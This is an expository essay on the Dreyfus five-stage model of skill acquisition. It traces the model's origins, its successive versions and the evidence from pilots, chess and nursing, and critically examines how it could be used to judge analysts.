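# The five-stage model of skill acquisition and its use in judging analysts

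## Where the model came from and what it was meant to do

The five-stage model of skill acquisition, often called the Dreyfus model, describes how a person's thinking changes as they learn a skill through instruction and practice. Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in February 1980 in a short report for the US Air Force, which wanted better ways to train pilots for emergencies. Stuart worked in operations research, the use of mathematics to plan and run complex activities, and Hubert was a philosopher. Educators in nursing, medicine and other fields have since adopted the model.

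The best-known version of the model has five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can recognise without experience, such as the number on a speedometer. An advanced beginner also notices patterns that can only be learned from examples, such as the sound of a racing engine. A competent performer chooses a goal and uses it to decide which details matter. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out a response. In familiar situations, an expert sees the response at once as well.

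The brothers' central claim was that learners move through this sequence from the abstract to the concrete. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, contrasted this with what they called the accepted "Piagetian view", after the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, "that proficiency increases as one moves from the concrete to the abstract". They argued that beginners need abstract rules because they have nothing else to go on, and that only experience of concrete cases lets them improve further. For example, a new chess player adds up the values of the pieces, while a strong player looks at the board and a good move comes to mind.

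Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus supported the model with research on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or A alone. In 1972 experimenters gave 24 people both this abstract version and a version about sorting post, in which they had to check that every sealed letter carried a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two people solved the postal version and seven solved the abstract one. The result shows that a familiar setting helps people to reason, but it is weak evidence about learning, since the experimenters did not follow anyone from beginner to expert.

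### Two critics of rules

Both brothers had their own reasons to distrust rules. Hubert had spent fifteen years criticizing the hopes of early artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Many of them expected to build a computer with the reasoning ability of an adult human within a few decades, and in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon made such a forecast for 1985 (Brey, 2001). Hubert responded in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he argued that human expertise depends mainly on informal, unconscious processes that formal rules cannot fully capture, an argument he drew from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

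AI researchers objected publicly to this. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert singled out the suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. He replied that whether an arm can intercept a ball is a routine problem in control engineering, and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty have no bearing on it. His reply was fair, and it shows a weakness in arguments of this type, since a description of how people do something doesn't establish what a machine could do by other means.

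In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, the Dreyfus brothers described two camps in AI that had competed since the early 1950s, one treating computers as systems for manipulating symbols and the other using them to model the brain. Hubert's early criticism was directed at the symbol camp, while today's language models descend from the brain-modelling camp.

Stuart came from the opposite side of the argument. He had worked as a programmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had written a textbook with Richard Bellman on dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best series of decisions. He later wrote about the limits of the mathematical models used in his own profession.

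### From cockpit drills to five stages

In November 1978 the Air Force sponsored a conference in San Francisco on how aircrews make decisions in emergencies. *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training* (Lucaccini, 1979) records the talks. At the time, Air Force instructors used two methods. In the older one, Boldface, pilots memorised the emergency steps printed in bold type in their flight manual and sat frequent written tests on them. The newer one, situational emergency training, took pilots through realistic scenarios, because a standard drill sometimes needs changing to fit the situation. The Air Force had adopted it for the F-15 fighter.

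At the conference, the brothers sorted performers into three levels, novice, proficient and master, and asked at which levels explicit rules could account for the skill. They answered that rules could account for novices and maxims for proficient performers. A maxim is advice that makes sense only to someone with some experience, such as the chess player's "avoid an unbalanced pawn structure". They said neither rules nor maxims could produce a master, and they advised trainers who wanted masters to avoid maxims.

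Ward Edwards, a psychologist who worked in decision analysis, spoke at the same meeting and agreed that a good pilot recognises situations and does not stop to deliberate. But from watching NASA train astronauts, he concluded that planners should work out the right response to every foreseeable emergency on the ground, using formal analysis where the choice was hard, and then teach pilots to match each situation to its response. He said that in at least 90 per cent of the cases he knew, a pilot had to make an emergency decision in the air only because somebody had failed to do the analysis beforehand. Edwards therefore attributed the quality of a pilot's quick, sure response to earlier analysis by someone else, while the brothers attributed it to the pilot's own experience.

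Three months later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1979), in *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models*, developed the three levels into three models of emergency behaviour. In the simplest, the pilot notes separate facts, such as an altitude of 200 feet and a short runway, and applies a rule that links that combination to control movements. In the intermediate model, the pilot recognises the type of situation but needs maxims to choose the action. In the most advanced, the pilot sees the landing as similar to a remembered typical case, notices when it stops fitting, and then sees it as a different case that calls for a different action. The brothers concluded that only training on the most advanced model could produce highly skilled responses.

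The February 1980 report extended this scheme to five stages. The brothers collected descriptions of how a task looks to people at different points in learning it: an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players, interviews with pilots, and flight manuals. They did no experiment of their own. They then arranged the changes in order and illustrated them with examples from chess, flying and learning a foreign language. The report covered only "directed" learning, in which the learner has an instructor or a manual.

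The model was meant to help people who design training. The brothers argued that a designer who knows a trainee's stage knows which capacity the trainee can acquire next. In a companion paper, they used the stages to criticise an emergency-training proposal from Perceptronics, the company that had organised the San Francisco conference.

The stage names have changed since then, which can mislead anyone comparing early and late accounts. In 1980 they were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. A pilot who could see that the aircraft was too high on its approach, and knew a guideline for correcting it, counted as competent. Stuart Dreyfus's 1981 list dropped mastery and added advanced beginner, which covered the pilot's ability. It kept "competence" for people who choose a goal and plan around it.

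### Business, nursing and the 2021 restatement

Stuart applied the model to business in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding* (Dreyfus, 1981). Critics were then blaming the decline of American management on too much quantitative analysis, and Ronald Howard, a leading decision analyst, had published a defence of the field that attacked an unpublished manuscript of Stuart's. Stuart replied that mathematical models reproduce the thinking of the lower stages and cannot replace a proven expert in a messy, real situation. He illustrated the stages with driving, chess and marketing management, and admitted that he could only speculate about marketing because he had no experience of it. He asked readers to test his descriptions of the stages against their own skills and to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions rang true.

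The brothers developed the argument for a wider public in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Meanwhile Patricia Benner, a nursing scholar, applied the stages to nurses, and her examples are now among the model's best known. In one, an expert nurse who knows her patient sees from his colour, his eyes and a tremor that his heart is about to stop. She adjusts his drugs and ventilator in time, having noticed the signs before the monitors showed a clear change. Medical educators later adopted the model, and researchers have used it to study how anaesthetists train.

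*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), by B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus, both of Berkeley, is the most recent full statement of the model. They apply it to activities ranging from walking down a crowded street to firefighting, because they think people in general develop an intuitive familiarity with whatever they do often. They also bring back mastery with a new meaning. In 1980 the word meant moments of complete absorption in which an expert surpasses their usual level. They now treat such moments as a passing state and make mastery an optional sixth stage, reserved for experts who risk failure to go beyond what normally works.

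### What an analyst does

Unlike pilots and nurses, who act on what they see, analysts help someone else to act. They include the operations researcher who works out how many spare parts an airline should stock, the intelligence officer who assesses for a minister whether a neighbouring army is about to attack, and the data analyst who explains to a retailer why sales fell. A computer system can do such work too.

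Many analysts build formal models. Stuart Dreyfus defined this as breaking a situation into separate elements and reassembling it with rules that relate them. When an oil refinery blends petrol, for example, some elements are facts, such as the stock of each ingredient, and others are choices, such as how much of each to use. The rules determine which blends are permissible and what each one costs, so a computer can find the cheapest. This works well because everybody agrees on the facts, the permitted actions and the goal. Stuart called a problem unstructured when there is no agreed list of these, and he thought most business problems were unstructured.

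Decision analysis is formal modelling of choices under uncertainty. Edwards told the San Francisco conference that every decision depends on the answers to two questions, "what is at stake, and what are the odds". An analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each, assigns every outcome a probability and a value, and computes which option is best on average. Analysts usually draw this as a tree, with branches for choices and chance events.

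In this invented example, a manager must decide whether to launch a product. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance of strong demand, which would earn $10 million, and a 0.6 chance of weak demand, which would lose $4 million. She can also pay $1 million for a trial that will reveal the demand, then launch only if it is strong. The analyst finds the expected value by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

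| Option | Strong demand (0.4) | Weak demand (0.6) | Expected value, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | +10 | −4 | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Run the trial, launch only if demand is strong | +9 | −1 | 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is the best option. The analyst can also check how much this result depends on the manager's guess about demand. If p is the probability of strong demand, launching now is worth 14p − 4 and the trial is worth 10p − 1, so the trial is best for any p between 0.1 and 0.75. Above that range she should launch at once, and below it she should drop the product. She can therefore choose without knowing p precisely. The arithmetic is sound, but the probabilities, payoffs and list of options came from somebody's judgement, and the tree leaves out any option that nobody thought of.

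Decision support is the broader term for any tool or service that gives people information, forecasts or calculations and leaves the choice to them. The tree becomes decision support when the analyst hands it to the manager. An expert system is a computer program that applies if–then rules, usually gathered from human specialists, to new cases in a narrow field. Henry Halff of the US Office of Naval Research told the 1978 conference that researchers had had some success in representing an expert's procedures this way, and that such programs might generate practice cases for trainee pilots. He doubted that they could represent a pilot's mental model of the aircraft more than superficially.

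### Thinking, results and reliance

Anyone who has to judge an analyst may want to know how the analyst thinks, how good the results are, and how far other people can rely on the advice. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Suppose a veteran of forty launches looks at the manager's product and immediately says it will sell. We can learn something about how she thinks from her speed and the absence of any calculation, but we need her record to know whether she is right more often than the tree, or than a coin. Whether the manager should stake $4 million on her word also depends on whether anyone has kept that record, whether she knows which products fall outside her experience, and whether she gains from a launch.

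The five stages describe how a performer thinks. The brothers defined them in 1980 by four mental functions (recollection, recognition, decision and awareness), and accuracy is not among them. Their advice to trainers assumed that a trainee could do better work without reaching a higher stage. They warned that sophisticated aids might improve performance at one level but block progress to the next, or even push the trainee back to an earlier one.

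The Dreyfus brothers believed that higher stages bring better results. Stuart wrote in 1981 that in driving, chess and poker, experience combined with talent demonstrably changes how people see the task and improves their performance. He could not show this for management, because luck is hard to tell from skill when decisions happen once and chance affects the outcome. He therefore took it "as axiomatic" that experienced, talented managers decide better, and conceded that if this assumption were false, his conclusions about mathematical models would be unjustified. Most analysts work in fields that resemble management more than chess, so for them the link between stage and performance needs separate evidence.

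Relying on experts is harder still, because under this model they often cannot explain what they do. Stuart described the choice as "transparent and novice or mysterious and expert", and chose the expert. He quoted two critics, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who had objected in 1976 that relying on advisers with a reputation for wisdom leaves the public at the mercy of a process nobody understands. He recommended that a decision-maker who lacks expertise, and whose experts disagree, pick the most reliable one. He argued that life makes all of us more or less expert in deciding whom to trust, but offered no evidence that people are good at this.

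## What changes from one stage to the next

The stages differ in what a performer notices, how they choose an action and how involved they feel. Driving is the easiest example to follow. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004), which summarises the first chapter of *Mind over Machine*, traces a driver through all five stages. Rousse and Dreyfus later described the steps between stages more fully.

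### A driver at each stage

The brothers called the features that a novice notices, such as the number on the speedometer, context-free. An instructor supplies rules that link these features to actions, such as changing into second gear when the needle reaches 10. The novice works out what to do by applying the rules to separate elements, which Rousse and Dreyfus call calculative deliberation. A feature is context-free only in relation to the skill being learned. Learner drivers, for example, don't need to be taught to tell a truck from a motorcycle because they could already do that before their first lesson.

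Simple rules often fail on real roads. A car stalls if the driver changes up too early on a hill or with a heavy load. On a wet bend, a novice might slow to the speed on the sign without knowing whether that is slow enough for the surface. Novices may be eager to do well, but they are detached from the choice of action because it came from a rule, and they can blame the rule if it goes wrong. In 1981 Dreyfus added that a novice under stress may be too busy with readings and responses to hear the instructor.

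With practice, learners begin to recognise what the brothers called situational aspects, such as the sound of a racing engine or the head tilt of a driver reading a phone. No list of features captures the sound, so the instructor has to point it out when it happens. The instructor can then use maxims, which refer to aspects. One maxim is to change up when the engine sounds as if it is racing.

Advanced beginners also learn more features and rules, which Rousse and Dreyfus do not regard as a change in kind. This makes driving harder for a while, because the learner now has to deal with the sound of the engine, the mirrors, the fuel gauge, the car behind and the instructor's last remark, with no sense of which matters most. Advanced beginners are still detached, and they find even routine driving exhausting.

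Competent drivers deal with the overload by choosing a perspective, a goal-based way of seeing the situation that determines which elements matter and which they can ignore. The goal can be broad, such as arriving quickly instead of enjoying the scenery, or narrow, such as getting round the next bend safely. A competent driver leaving a motorway on a curved slip road considers her speed, the road surface and how urgent the journey is, and concludes that she is going too fast. She then decides whether to ease off the accelerator, lift her foot completely or brake, and when to do it.

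She can't look up which perspective to choose in a manual, because situations differ in more ways than anyone could list. She has to choose without knowing whether she is right, so she feels responsible for what follows. She is relieved if she gets round the curve smoothly and shaken if the car starts to skid. At this stage the performer is detached while choosing but involved in the outcome. Rousse and Dreyfus add that many learners get stuck here, because rules are comfortable and competence is often good enough. These learners may keep to a plan when a different one would work better.

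A proficient driver no longer has to choose a perspective. Approaching a bend on a rainy day, he feels at once that he is going dangerously fast. In the model, intuition means seeing what a familiar situation calls for without working it out. He sees the problem intuitively but not yet the response, so he still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. He is more likely to get round the bend safely than the competent driver, who also spends time working out whether she is going too fast.

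The brothers put intuition about the problem before intuition about the response because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it. A learner therefore needs more experience to know which reaction works. Proficient performers can also notice when something is missing, because experience has taught them what is normal. A driver at this stage might notice the lack of oncoming traffic on a road that is usually busy.

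Experts also see how to respond. The driver's foot simply comes off the accelerator. Dreyfus explains that an expert has learned to divide situations that once looked alike into smaller groups, each with its own response. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the same process in their 1979 work on pilots. A pilot's single idea of a normal landing splits into landings with strong crosswinds on short runways, strong crosswinds on long runways and so on, until every case in a group calls for the same action. The pilot then no longer needs a maxim to choose between actions.

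Experts are involved in what they are doing throughout. Pilots at this stage report that they no longer feel they are flying an aeroplane, only that they are flying. Experts can also change perspective without stopping to think. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of a baseball outfielder running to catch a ball that was hit harder than he expected. Once he sees that he can't catch it, the position of the wall and the speed of the batter begin to matter, and he moves accordingly. All this applies to familiar situations, and critics dispute how often experts act without deliberating.

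### Why involvement matters

Emotional involvement is the least obvious part of these descriptions. Dreyfus accepted that commitment helps motivate beginners, but he argued that rules can give way to intuition because the learner has an emotional stake in choosing a perspective. Joy strengthens the perspectives that worked, and remorse weakens those that failed. He advised learners to replay their successes and mistakes without analysing them.

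His main evidence was Patricia Benner's research on nurses. She found that trainees who resisted involvement stagnated, and that those who relied on keeping track of every rule eventually burned out. These findings fit his explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that nurses who are good at the work come to care about it more. He supported his advice against analysing mistakes only by saying that experience shows it to be right. A simple test would be to ask some trainees to analyse their errors and others only to recall them.

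### The same stages in marketing

Stuart Dreyfus also applied the stages to a marketing manager, whose work is closer to an analyst's. The example is speculative, but it shows what the stages might look like in an office.

A novice manager uses demographic data and a theory of consumer behaviour to calculate the sales each marketing plan would bring, then combines the results with cost and market share by a fixed method. An advanced beginner also considers factors that take experience to judge, such as how well the company's products are positioned against their rivals. She weights all these factors and computes a score for each possible new product and for launching nothing. A competent manager examines everything, decides to enter a market, then ignores the arguments against entering while he works out which product to offer.

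As evidence builds up, the proficient manager realises without calculation that the company needs to reposition a product. She then compares several ways of doing so against explicit criteria. The expert sees that a product should be launched, because the situation resembles others in which such a launch succeeded. He may check a few facts afterwards, but he compares the alternatives formally only if he has to persuade a superior.

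That last detail makes it hard to infer a stage from a document. An expert who must justify a decision may hand over the same scoring table as an advanced beginner. Dreyfus thought most experienced middle managers were proficient, and one of his reasons was that they had to defend their decisions to people above them. Analysts are usually in the same position, since their clients expect reasons. An analyst's report will therefore contain explicit reasoning, whichever stage the analyst has reached.

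Dreyfus classed a Class A chess player (a strong amateur) as competent, a master as proficient and a grandmaster as an expert. Players earn these ranks by their results, so in chess a higher stage goes with better play because of how he assigned the stages. Marketing managers and most analysts have no such ranks.

### Sixteen combinations, five stages

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's 1980 report, which used the older stage names, defined the stages more formally, using four mental functions that each have a primitive and a sophisticated form.

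| Function | Primitive form | Sophisticated form | Stage at which the sophisticated form appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | Non-situational | Situational | Competent |
| Recognition | Decomposed | Holistic | Proficient |
| Decision | Analytical | Intuitive | Expert |
| Awareness | Monitoring | Absorbed | Master |

Recollection becomes situational when the performer can recognise aspects from past examples. Recognition becomes holistic when the performer sees a whole situation as similar to an earlier one, and some elements stand out as important. Decision becomes intuitive when the right action comes to mind along with the situation. Awareness becomes absorbed when the performer stops self-monitoring and gives all their attention to the task.

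A novice has the primitive form of all four functions, and each later stage changes one of them. The brothers claimed that the functions must change in this order, because the sophisticated form of each one presupposes the sophisticated forms of the functions above it. If 0 stands for a primitive function and 1 for a sophisticated one, in the order of the table, a novice is 0000 and a competent performer is 1000. Four functions with two forms each give 16 possible profiles, but under the brothers' claim a 1 can never follow a 0, so only 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111 remain.

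| Number of sophisticated functions | Possible profiles | Profiles that fit the order | Excluded profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The 1980 model can therefore be tested by checking whether any of the other 11 profiles occur. The brothers also held that learners develop the four functions one at a time and always in the same order, out of 24 possible orders.

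The excluded profile 0010 describes a person who recognises neither aspects nor whole situations, yet decides intuitively, such as a learner on a second driving lesson who ignores the rules and brakes on a bend because it feels right. Beginners do seem to act on hunches like this. *A spiral model of musical decision-making* describes the researcher Baylor's proposal that the availability of intuition follows a U shape: it is high among novices, falls at an intermediate stage and rises again among experts. Baylor cites research in which children seemed to lose their feel for musical phrases when they first learned formal notation.

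If any decision made without working it out counts as intuitive, then the combination 0010 occurs and the model is wrong. The brothers could reply that their report covered only learners with an instructor or a manual, which excludes a child who picks up music by ear. They could also reply that they meant something narrower by intuition, a response that comes from a vast store of similar situations, which a beginner lacks. Baylor also distinguishes the two kinds of intuition and calls the novice's kind "immature intuition".

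The narrower definition protects the model but makes it harder to test. If deciding intuitively means acting on a recognised whole situation, then it requires holistic recognition by definition, whatever the facts about learning. Holistic recognition likewise requires experience of similar cases by definition. These two definitions alone exclude eight of the 11 profiles, so no observation could show that any of the eight exists.

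The other three, 0001, 1001 and 1101, describe people who become completely absorbed in a task while still deciding analytically. Researchers could settle by observation whether such people exist. A beginner engrossed in a new computer game, still consciously following its rules, looks like one. The brothers argued that full absorption becomes possible only when the performer no longer needs principles and can stop monitoring, but they offered no evidence that beginners never reach it.

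To test all 11, a researcher would need to measure each function separately. For example, they could show drivers short films of traffic to find out which patterns they recognise, and use a different task to record how they choose an action. The researcher would also need evidence from learners to establish whether separate stages exist at all.

### How the versions differ

The brothers changed the names and boundaries of the stages several times. The table below compares the versions by what the performer can do.

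| What the performer does | 1980 | 1981 and 1986 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies rules to context-free features | Novice | Novice | Novice |
| Recognises aspects but gives them equal weight | Competence | Advanced beginner | Advanced beginner |
| Chooses a goal to decide what matters | No separate stage | Competent | Competent |
| Sees what matters, works out the response | Proficiency | Proficient | Proficient |
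| Sees the response at once | Expertise | Expert | Expert |
| Is completely absorbed for a time | Mastery | No separate stage | A passing state |
| Goes beyond what normally works | No separate stage | No separate stage | Mastery |

The 1981 version still had four functions with two forms each, but Stuart Dreyfus replaced awareness with salience, the sense that some elements matter more than others. Salience begins when the performer chooses a goal. *Mind over Machine* then replaced the functions with the four columns below, as Dreyfus reproduced them in 2004.

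| Stage | Components | Perspective | Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Competent | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached understanding and deciding, involved in the outcome |
| Proficient | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Analytic | Involved understanding, detached deciding |
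| Expert | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

Components are the elements the performer can perceive, and commitment is how immersed the performer is in understanding the situation, deciding and living with the result. An "experienced" perspective is one that simply occurs to the performer. Replacing awareness with commitment changed the model's substance as well as its wording. In the 1980 version, performers monitor themselves through the first four stages and become absorbed only at the fifth. In the later table, involvement begins at the competent stage and grows from there.

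Rousse and Dreyfus kept this table in 2021 but renamed the decision column "action", which suits their view that an expert in a familiar situation acts without making a decision.

The words for advice changed too. In 1980, a "guideline" was a second-stage principle that treated all aspects as equally important. A "maxim" was advice for proficient performers on what to do once some aspects already stood out. Stuart kept this distinction in 1981, when the second stage became the advanced beginner. By 2004 he had dropped "guideline" and gave maxims to advanced beginners, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that a maxim requires some understanding of its field. Using maxims is therefore a sign of a proficient analyst in the 1981 version and of an advanced beginner in the later ones.

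Some popular summaries add to the confusion by putting the four functions from 1980 under the five stage names from 1986. This gives the competent performer holistic recognition and the proficient performer intuitive decisions, each a stage too early. In *Mind over Machine*, competent people have to choose their perspective and proficient people have to work out their response. The summaries also make the expert permanently absorbed, whereas the 1980 version described absorption in a master's exceptional moments. Academic papers can mix the versions too. *Competence perceptions of veterinary nursing students and registered veterinary nurses in Ireland* gives the stages as novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and mastery, with no expert stage.

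Other summaries add things that the brothers left out. *Novice to Expert* (Lester, 2005), a short guide for people who assess professional skills, sets two scales side by side. Lester adapted one from the brothers' 1981 and 1984 publications, and it follows the 1981 functions closely. The other, from the 2003 professional standards of the Institute of Conservation in London, includes the standard of the person's work and how much supervision they need. For example, a novice's work is unlikely to be satisfactory without close supervision, while an expert achieves excellence with relative ease.

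Employers may find the conservation scale more useful, because they want to know whether they can trust someone's work. But the scale includes good work in its definition of "expert", so an assessor can't use its ratings as evidence that people who think like experts give better advice. A researcher could test that with the brothers' own definitions, by comparing analysts' stages with their results.

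### More than one stage at a time

Rousse and Dreyfus made two concessions in 2021 that loosen the sequence. They accept that a learner may combine the novice and advanced beginner stages by tinkering. Someone learning Photoshop, for example, may read a few pages of the manual, start experimenting, and return to the manual only when stuck, learning rules and aspects together. They also accept that, among musicians who copy other players before learning any formal rules, the most talented may begin as advanced beginners. In the 1980 notation, such a musician starts at 1000 and skips 0000. That profile is permitted, so the model still has five stages, but the claim that learners normally start from rules becomes weaker.

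In the five-stage model, a person's stage can also vary with the situation. An expert driver in a country where people drive on the other side of the road has to keep thinking about which way to turn. A musician who plays expertly in small clubs may need a new maxim in a large venue, such as moving away from the amplifier when it starts to whine. Rousse and Dreyfus say that an expert can move among all five stages in a single performance.

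The brothers had allowed for some of this in 1979. They wrote that a pilot would respond to some emergencies by rules, to some with the help of maxims and to others immediately, depending on experience. They also described mixed cases, in which an emergency involves several skills and the pilot is better at some than at others. In one, a pilot finds that the aircraft is not responding and recognises nothing familiar. He works out from the instruments that a critical control device has failed, remembers the instruction to eject, and ejects without having to think about the movements. In another, an experienced pilot in an unfamiliar aircraft knows which manoeuvre he needs but has to work out how to move the controls.

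A stage describes how someone performs a particular task, so a rating should name the task. An analyst who has forecast supermarket sales for 20 years may see at once what is wrong with a grocery forecast but have to work from rules when a client asks about demand for a new drug. That client would learn very little from hearing that she is an expert analyst.

These concessions make the model more realistic but also harder to refute. If an experienced performer starts following rules, a defender can say that the situation was unfamiliar, and nobody has an agreed way to measure unfamiliarity. The one firm limit Rousse and Dreyfus keep is that a novice cannot jump straight to competence. A new analyst who chose a sensible goal in her first week, and used it to decide which facts mattered, would seem to break that limit. A defender could still reply that she had learned to do this in an earlier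 job.

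## What evidence there is for the stages

Researchers have good evidence that experienced people think differently from beginners. They have much less evidence that learners pass through five distinct stages, because most studies compare people with different amounts of experience instead of following the same people as they learn. Several researchers also sorted people into the stages at the outset, so their results could not show whether the stages exist.

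### What the brothers relied on in 1980

Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew most fully on the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of learning to improvise jazz for their 1980 report. They adapted it to speaking a second language because they expected more readers to know that experience. The report's language learner, who hears meaningless noises, then phrases and finally whole sentences, is therefore based on a pianist's experience, not on a study of language learners.

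In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the Dreyfus brothers wrote that they had studied airline pilots, chess players, drivers and adult learners of a second language, and had seen the same pattern in all of them. In *Unveiling professional development* (2006), a critical review of stage models, Dall'Alba and Sandberg objected that the brothers did not report how many people they had studied, in what settings or by what method. The nursing scholar Patricia Benner later gave a different list in *Using the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, writing that the brothers based the model on chess players, Air Force pilots, and army tank drivers and commanders. The brothers may have done more work after 1980, but readers cannot check it.

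First-person accounts are a reasonable source for what a skill feels like but a weaker one for how it developed, since people looking back over years of practice may not remember when each change happened. The accounts also came mostly from people who had become good, so we can't tell from them whether those who gave up or stayed mediocre went through the same early steps.

The Dreyfus brothers expected some readers to want laboratory evidence, but argued that it would mislead. Drawing on the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and on Merleau-Ponty, they argued that an experimenter who wants precise control removes the familiar setting that gives a task its meaning. The people in the experiment then have only separate elements to combine, and the experimenter concludes that people always think this way.

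The Dreyfus brothers argued that laboratories distort behaviour, and cited research by Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen on judges who set bail and passed sentences. In the laboratory, the judges followed published guidelines. In court, where the researchers watched them unobtrusively, the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The brothers concluded that experience had taught the judges to trust experts instead of applying rules.

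The finding is a good reason to be careful with simulated sentencing, but it gives little support to the five-stage model. The judges were equally experienced in both settings, so the difference between settings is not evidence of how skill grows. Following the probation officer's recommendation is a simple rule that a new judge could apply on the first day. And if judges behave differently when they know a researcher is studying them, pilots may also describe their flying differently when a researcher interviews them.

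The brothers did accept some laboratory results. They cited the psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin, who used very simple detection, search and attention tasks to distinguish two ways of processing information. Controlled processing is slow and takes attention, while automatic processing runs by itself once the right input appears. Automatic processing develops when familiar situations always require the same sequence of operations. These results support the idea that practice makes slow, effortful work quick.

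However, Schneider and Shiffrin described two kinds of processing, not five stages. Their condition that the sequence must always be the same is also strict, and a marketing manager rarely faces the same launch twice. Automatic processing could also be a rule that someone has practised until it no longer needs attention, which is the explanation the brothers wanted to avoid. The brothers wrote that there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" that the brain stores learned patterns as abstract rules, though they granted that no argument ruled it out. But that lack of evidence does not support their alternative, that the brain stores examples.

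### The card puzzle after 1980

The brothers' most striking evidence was the 1972 card study, in which people did far better with letters and stamps than with abstract symbols. Other researchers had trouble replicating this result. *Facilitation of reasoning by realism* (1979), which appeared three months before the brothers' report, describes five experiments comparing abstract and realistic versions of the puzzle, none of which found that realistic material helped.

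In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox tried the postal version on American students and could not reproduce the effect. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* series gives a likely reason: in Britain, where the original study took place, unsealed letters cost less to post, so the rule about sealed letters and stamps matched something people knew. Griggs and Cox also asked students to imagine that they were police officers checking that everyone drinking beer in a bar was old enough. This puzzle has the same logical form, and 75 per cent solved it, according to Big Think.

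The American results weaken the brothers' statement that people do dramatically better when a task is concrete and everyday, because letters and envelopes are concrete in Florida too. But the results fit the brothers' broader claim that people use their experience to reason, arguably better than the original study did. Griggs and Cox's explanation, as InThinking summarises it, is that people in a familiar context draw on relevant past experience and not on the logic of the cards.

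That explanation has a limit, because the students had presumably never worked as police officers. The second part of Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes the resulting view in the field, that people seemed to use knowledge more abstract than specific memories and more concrete than formal logic. Such knowledge falls between the context-free rules that the brothers attributed to novices and the remembered situations that they attributed to experts. The failure to reproduce the postal result therefore removes one of the model's supporting examples, but it isn't evidence against the stages, which the card studies never tested.

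### Nurses

Benner's research on nurses is the best-known evidence for the model. For *From Novice to Expert* (1984), her team interviewed nurses in groups of four to six at several hospitals between 1979 and 1981. She wanted to know what nurses do that makes a difference to patients, and what experience teaches them. She had adopted the model as part of her framework before she began, and used its stages to organise what the nurses told her.

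In *From beginner to expert*, Benner, Tanner and Chesla (1992) reported on a larger group, 105 nurses from the adult, children's and newborn intensive care units of eight hospitals. The nurses told stories from their practice in group interviews. The researchers also observed some of them closely and interviewed them about their personal histories. They described four levels of practice, starting with the advanced beginner. Their stated purpose was to explain the Dreyfus model further, so they were not testing it.

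In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* (2008), the psychologists Gobet and Chassy examined how Benner's team had assigned nurses to stages. Even in its most extensive study, published in 1996, the team had used years of experience and supervisors' judgements. Gobet and Chassy objected that neither measure is reliable or always matches expertise.

Colleagues can agree about who is skilled but have different reasons for thinking so. Dall'Alba and Sandberg describe a team of experienced engineers who named the same few people as the most skilful among them, but each engineer credited those people with more of the particular skills that he or she had. Similarly, supervisors may well agree about who the best nurses are, but that would not show that those nurses think in the way the model describes. *Benner and expertise in nursing* (1995) makes a related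 complaint, that Benner's work amounts to a retreat into tradition and authority.

Sorting nurses by experience causes a further problem. Suppose a researcher scores nurses from 0 to 80 on how quickly they see what a patient needs. At one hospital, every nurse's score rises steadily by 10 points a year. At another, every nurse's score stays the same for two years and then jumps 20 points. The researcher divides the nurses at each hospital into four groups by experience, with the nurses spread evenly across the years.

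| Years of experience | Average, steady improvement | Average, sudden jumps | Scores within the group, steady improvement | Scores within the group, sudden jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 10 | 0 to 20 | All 10 |
| 2–4 | 30 | 30 | 20 to 40 | All 30 |
| 4–6 | 50 | 50 | 40 to 60 | All 50 |
| 6–8 | 70 | 70 | 60 to 80 | All 70 |

The group averages are identical, so a researcher who describes a typical nurse in each group would report four levels at both hospitals. Only the individual scores show that the first hospital has no stages. Real nurses would also jump at different times, making the jumps even harder to see when comparing groups. Benner's team could therefore have found their levels whether nurses develop in steps or gradually.

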